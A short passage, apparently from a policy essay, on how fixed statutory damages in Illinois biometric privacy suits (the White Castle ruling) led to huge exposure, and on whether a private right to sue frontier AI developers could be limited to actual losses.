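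Private suits can also expose defendants to excessive damages. Illinois set a fixed sum for each violation, and its Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that every scan was a separate violation. The defendant, White Castle, estimated that it could owe $17 billion. The legislature cut the damages the following year. A right to sue frontier developers could avoid this problem by covering only actual losses. The hospital group, with $400 million at stake, would have reason to use it, but a patient who suffered distress without measurable loss from leaked records probably wouldn't.
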